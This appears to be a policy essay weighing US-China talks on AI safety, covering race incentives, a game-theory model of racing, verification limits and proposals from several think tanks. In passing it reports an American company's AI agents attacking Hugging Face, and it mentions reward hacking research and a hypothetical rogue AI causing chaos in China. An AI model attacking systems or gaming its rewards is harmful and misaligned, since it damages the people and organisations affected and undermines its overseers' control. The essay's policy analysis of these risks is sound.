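On September 8, Bessent gave the standard American objection to slowing down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Five days later, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published much the same reasoning on his personal blog. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. He wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Irene Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

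The New Indian Express applies a mathematical model of an AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to Amodei's proposal. The model has two players and four variables: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, which the modellers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to think a catastrophe would be more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls.

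Whether Beijing races to build frontier AI may depend on how bad it believes a disaster would be. Suppose, as a hypothetical, it thinks racing gives it a 30% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 5% chance of a disaster with a loss of 400. The expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 20, so it races. If it comes to believe that the disaster would mean a loss of 800, the expected loss rises to 40 and it stops. In this simple model, chip controls could also stop it without that change in belief, but they would have to cut its chance of winning below 20%.

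If the model is roughly right, showing Chinese officials what went wrong in American laboratories could do more for American safety than another round of controls. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls such honest disclosure "a huge way to influence China". The think tank wanted the US to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. But the briefing could backfire if Chinese officials decided that the danger came only from American companies, as some already believe.

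The US may also need China's agreement less than Bessent suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if Chinese developers couldn't follow the Americans. They learn from finished American models, published ideas and methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would learn from it later too, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates involve a lot of guesswork and cover only two of many ways to slow down.

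A bigger problem with a binding agreement on the pace of AI development is that nobody could check compliance. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. The New Indian Express argues that self-improving AI is even harder to observe. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions.

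### The case for talking

Advocates of dialogue rely on four claims:

1. An AI system built in one country can do serious harm in the other.
2. Each country is therefore safer if the other tests and contains its models well.
3. When the two sides know little about each other, they assume the worst and hurry.
4. A modest exchange costs little and doesn't require trust.

The first two are in good shape after the summer of 2026. An American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company, and Xiao adds that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the attack.

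The claim about ignorance and haste is weaker. Bessent and Liu both justified racing by what they expected others to do, which fits the claim. But Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and many Americans still believe that China is about to win. If published test results have not calmed them, a few meetings may not either. Better information probably helps most in a crisis, when an official has to decide within hours whether an intrusion was an accident.

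How much a dialogue would demand of the two governments depends on the kind of talks they hold. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the least demanding kind. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and describe how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments would not trade concessions. The proposal is modelled on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country affirmed a policy it already favoured and the negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing open weights.

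This design avoids most of Washington's objections, but it also limits what the talks can achieve, since countries that promise only what they would have done anyway may not change much. Sheehan, who calls the approach "parallel", had very low expectations of a grand bargain or a working hotline.

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further, by addressing the pace of AI development directly and defining a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down. It argues that this requires self-interest, not trust, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Its most useful proposal, which doesn't need a deal, is that American companies should publish their research on alignment and control even if Chinese companies publish nothing, because safer Chinese models are good for Americans too. This argument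 is persuasive for methods that only make a model safer, but less so for methods that also make it more capable, as Qwen's work on reward hacking did.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire thinks one goal of the talks should be agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Since he also wants tighter export controls to maximise the American lead, most of the burden would fall on China. An American official might defend this by saying that Chinese models have weaker safeguards and that anyone can download them. But it is hard to see why China would sign. If McGuire's goal became official US policy, the claim that safety talks are a form of containment would be largely correct.

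Xiao asks the most of both governments. She wants emergency contacts, a joint technical group and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She admits that the obstacles are more political than technical, and criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

The Brookings version is the most likely to survive the next quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, and the governments could still try something bolder later. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recommended low but nonzero expectations for the September summit, which still seems about right.

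### Which objections apply to researchers

Most of the objections concern promises between governments, and they apply differently to a conversation between an engineer from Google and an engineer from Alibaba.

| Objection | A binding agreement between governments | Contact between researchers |
|---|---|---|
| China gains by stalling | Serious, if Washington delays new restrictions | Barely applies, since researchers cannot delay a restriction |
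| Promises are vague and go unkept | Serious | Minor, since they can share findings without promising anything |
| The other side learns from what it hears | Serious if inspectors visit | Serious, because engineers know the useful details |
| China will want chips in return | Serious, though Washington can refuse | Does not apply, since no researcher can offer chips |
| Safety is a pretext for containment | Serious if the terms favour the US | Applies to motives, but a test result holds whatever the motive |
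| A political crisis ends the contact | Likely | Possible, through travel bans or nervous employers |
| Nobody can check compliance | Decisive for limits on pace | Applies only to claims about closed models or private tests |

The risk of giving away too much is higher between researchers than between diplomats, because researchers could reveal technical knowledge that a treasury official does not have, such as how to build a better hacking agent. A company can manage this risk by deciding before the meeting what its staff may discuss, and by starting with work it has already published.

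Researchers share this distrust of motives. Liu wrote that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. An Anthropic employee who met him would represent a company that wants to restrict his employer's chips, and would do better to say so at the start than to pretend that safety research is unrelated. Someone from a university or a company with a less outspoken chief executive might have an easier first conversation.

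Researchers also take a personal risk that officials mostly don't. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they need to be able to talk without fearing problems with later travel or trouble for their employers. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Chu's argument for talking could make these problems worse. If American agencies treat a workshop on reward hacking as a way to find Chinese weaknesses to exploit, Chinese security officials will have a good reason to stop engineers from attending.
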